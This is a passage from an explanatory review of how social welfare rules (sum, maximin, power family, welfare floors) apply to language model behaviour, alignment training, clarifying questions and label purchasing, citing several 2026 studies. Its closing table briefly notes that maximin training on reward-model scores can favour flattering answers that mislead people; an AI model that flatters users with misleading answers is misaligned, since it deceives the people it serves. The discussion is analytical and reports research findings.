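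Whoever writes a model's instructions can easily change the rule it follows, perhaps without meaning to. Shi and colleagues added persuasive text to the instructions of the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models. Promising rewards for equality and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and lowered efficiency by 7.3 and 6.3 respectively. Appeals to social norms and to the value of fairness raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, with fairness rising by 0.23 and efficiency falling by 17.9 under threats. Restricting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

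Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and several older ones on a different task. Each model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and judged whether its own share was acceptable. In one example, the pirate values all the treasure at $236 and receives items worth $73, more than a quarter of the total. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the matched human participant 61 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 agreed 67 per cent of the time.

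The models applied stricter standards than people did, and were especially likely to approve divisions in which nobody preferred another pirate's share. Some people accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. These standards don't require comparing wellbeing between people, because each pirate judges every share by their own values. The answers therefore don't show which social welfare function a model would follow if it were dividing the treasure for others.

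### When should an assistant ask a question?

A user who asks for a holiday plan or a picture leaves many details open. The assistant can ask about them, which takes the user's time, or guess, which works best for people with common tastes. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the power family to decide how many questions to ask.

In their model, a task has n yes-or-no details, and there are two types of user with opposite tastes. A user's taste differs from their type's on each detail with probability p. The assistant asks about k details and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is the number of correct guesses. The effort of answering a question therefore exactly cancels the benefit of getting that detail right.

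Suppose there are ten details, the two types are equally common and p is 10 per cent. With no questions, the assistant gets 5 details right on average. With one question, it infers the user's likely type and gets about 7.4 of the other nine right on average. A second question lowers the average to about 6.6, so the sum rule asks only one. But one user in ten gives an answer untypical of their type, and for these users the assistant gets on average only 0.9 of the nine guesses right.

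Park and colleagues apply the power family ex post, to the utilities users actually end up with. As γ rises, the assistant starts to hedge by mixing choices that suit both types. If p is low, it also asks more questions as γ first rises, but the optimal number of questions falls back to zero when γ is very high.

This happens because an extreme γ makes the rule give almost all its weight to users for whom every guess is wrong. In the example, an assistant that asks nothing can choose five details to suit each type, and the chance that all ten guesses are wrong is then about 6 in a million. After one question only nine guesses remain, and the chance that all nine are wrong is at least 12 in a million. The result depends on setting utility to zero when every guess is wrong, and on the size of the penalty for asking a question.

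In a test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the assistant had to work out which two each person liked best. Each question lowered a user's score by only 0.3 of what a correct detail added. The best number of questions was four at γ = 0, nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10. Asking all ten gave every user a score of 10 − 3 = 7, so there was no reason to stop asking at a high γ.

### Aligning a model by its effects on people

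Wojtowicz and colleagues give developers a way to choose a rule instead of accepting the lottery that pooled training produces. They measure each person's welfare as the gain over a model that chooses between responses at random. They describe a model by its overall effect on the features that people care about, not by its internal parameters.

This makes the problem much simpler, because each person's welfare is a linear function of the effect and the possible effects form a convex set with flat sides. Any effect inside the set corresponds to exactly one setting of the relevant parameters, so a developer can find the best effect by linear optimisation and work back to the model that produces it.

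Suppose Maya and Tom make two equally common kinds of request and prefer different responses to each. For the first kind, Maya's preferred response is better for her by 12 and worse for Tom by 4. For the second, it is better for her by 8 and worse for Tom by 6.

| Rule | Chance of Maya's response, first request | Chance of Maya's response, second request | Maya's welfare | Tom's welfare | Total |
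|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeller | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum, with nobody below 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Maximin | 15/16 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a welfare floor works like giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, the floor at 0 has the same effect as counting Tom's gains 4/3 times as much as Maya's, if ties between options are broken suitably. For maximin, Tom's gains count 3 times as much as Maya's.

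Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, both the sum rule and pooled training left some people worse off than random responses would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. These guarantees hold only if the chosen features capture what people care about, and the researchers leave measuring that to future work.

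### Whose preferences to collect

Human labels are expensive, so developers often ask another AI model to predict what people would say. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a priority rule to decide whose real answers to buy. Each person's "utility" is one minus the average squared error in the labels that represent them, and buying a real label removes the error in the predicted label it replaces.

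Ding and colleagues' method estimates the errors by comparing several AI models' predictions. It repeatedly buys the label that would raise the welfare score most, and they prove that this maximises the estimated score for any fixed budget. If γ is high enough and only one set of purchases maximises the lowest utility, that set is the ideal one.

The experiments mostly used synthetic people with known preferences. Buying 20 per cent of the labels raised average utility from about 82 to 90 per cent overall, and from about 77 to 87 per cent among the worst-represented tenth. Training language models on the resulting data improved average accuracy by 75 to 86 per cent as much as training them on only real labels did.

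Raising γ, the degree of priority for the worst represented, from 0 to 6 increased the utility of the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 percentage points when everyone had equal weight. The formula adds 0.5 to each utility, so even at γ = 6 a gain for someone at 0.77 counts only 1.8 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.90. A developer's decision to favour a particular group mattered far more in this setting. At γ = 0, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the population raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points and lowered the utility of others.

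### What the "utilities" measure

None of these numbers directly measures how well a person's life is going.

| Setting | What counts as utility | How it can differ from wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Veil experiments | Trees harvested | A tree may matter more to a poorer player |
| Maximin training | A reward model's score | People may prefer flattering answers that mislead them |
| Assigning work | Tasks received | More work need not benefit the recipient |
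| Asking questions | Details guessed correctly | A mistake about an allergy counts the same as one about a garnish |
| Buying labels | Accuracy of the labels | A rich person with unusual tastes can be the "worst off" |

The results about formulas still apply, because they hold for any numbers with the right structure. Under maximin, a whole training budget can go to one badly served user, and the power family needs a meaningful zero whether it adds up wellbeing or correct guesses. The moral arguments apply less well. Parfit's claim that benefits to worse-off people matter more is about how well their lives are going, and someone whose taste in emails is hard to predict may be doing very well.

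Differences in preference scores also may not reliably reflect how much people care. Under the standard formula, someone who chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time has a score difference about three times as large as someone who chooses it 73 per cent of the time. If each person has their own fitted scores, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, a consistent labeller can count for more than a hesitant or careless one who cares just as much.

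Preferences can also concern other people's lives. In the kidney data, a welfare floor protects survey respondents from a policy they dislike, but it does not protect patients from going without a kidney. A rule that gave priority to badly off patients would need data on the patients' own health and lifespan.

*AllotNet* (2026) addresses whom to help first when there isn't enough humanitarian aid. It warns that software guided by cost-effectiveness alone can classify the most vulnerable people as not worth helping, a concern close to Sen's objection to the sum rule. It proposes a simple model that learns from the judgements of people in many cultures and leaves the final decision to a person. The first test used a synthetic population with answers fixed in advance. Such a test can show whether the model recovers people's judgements about priority, but not whether those judgements are right.
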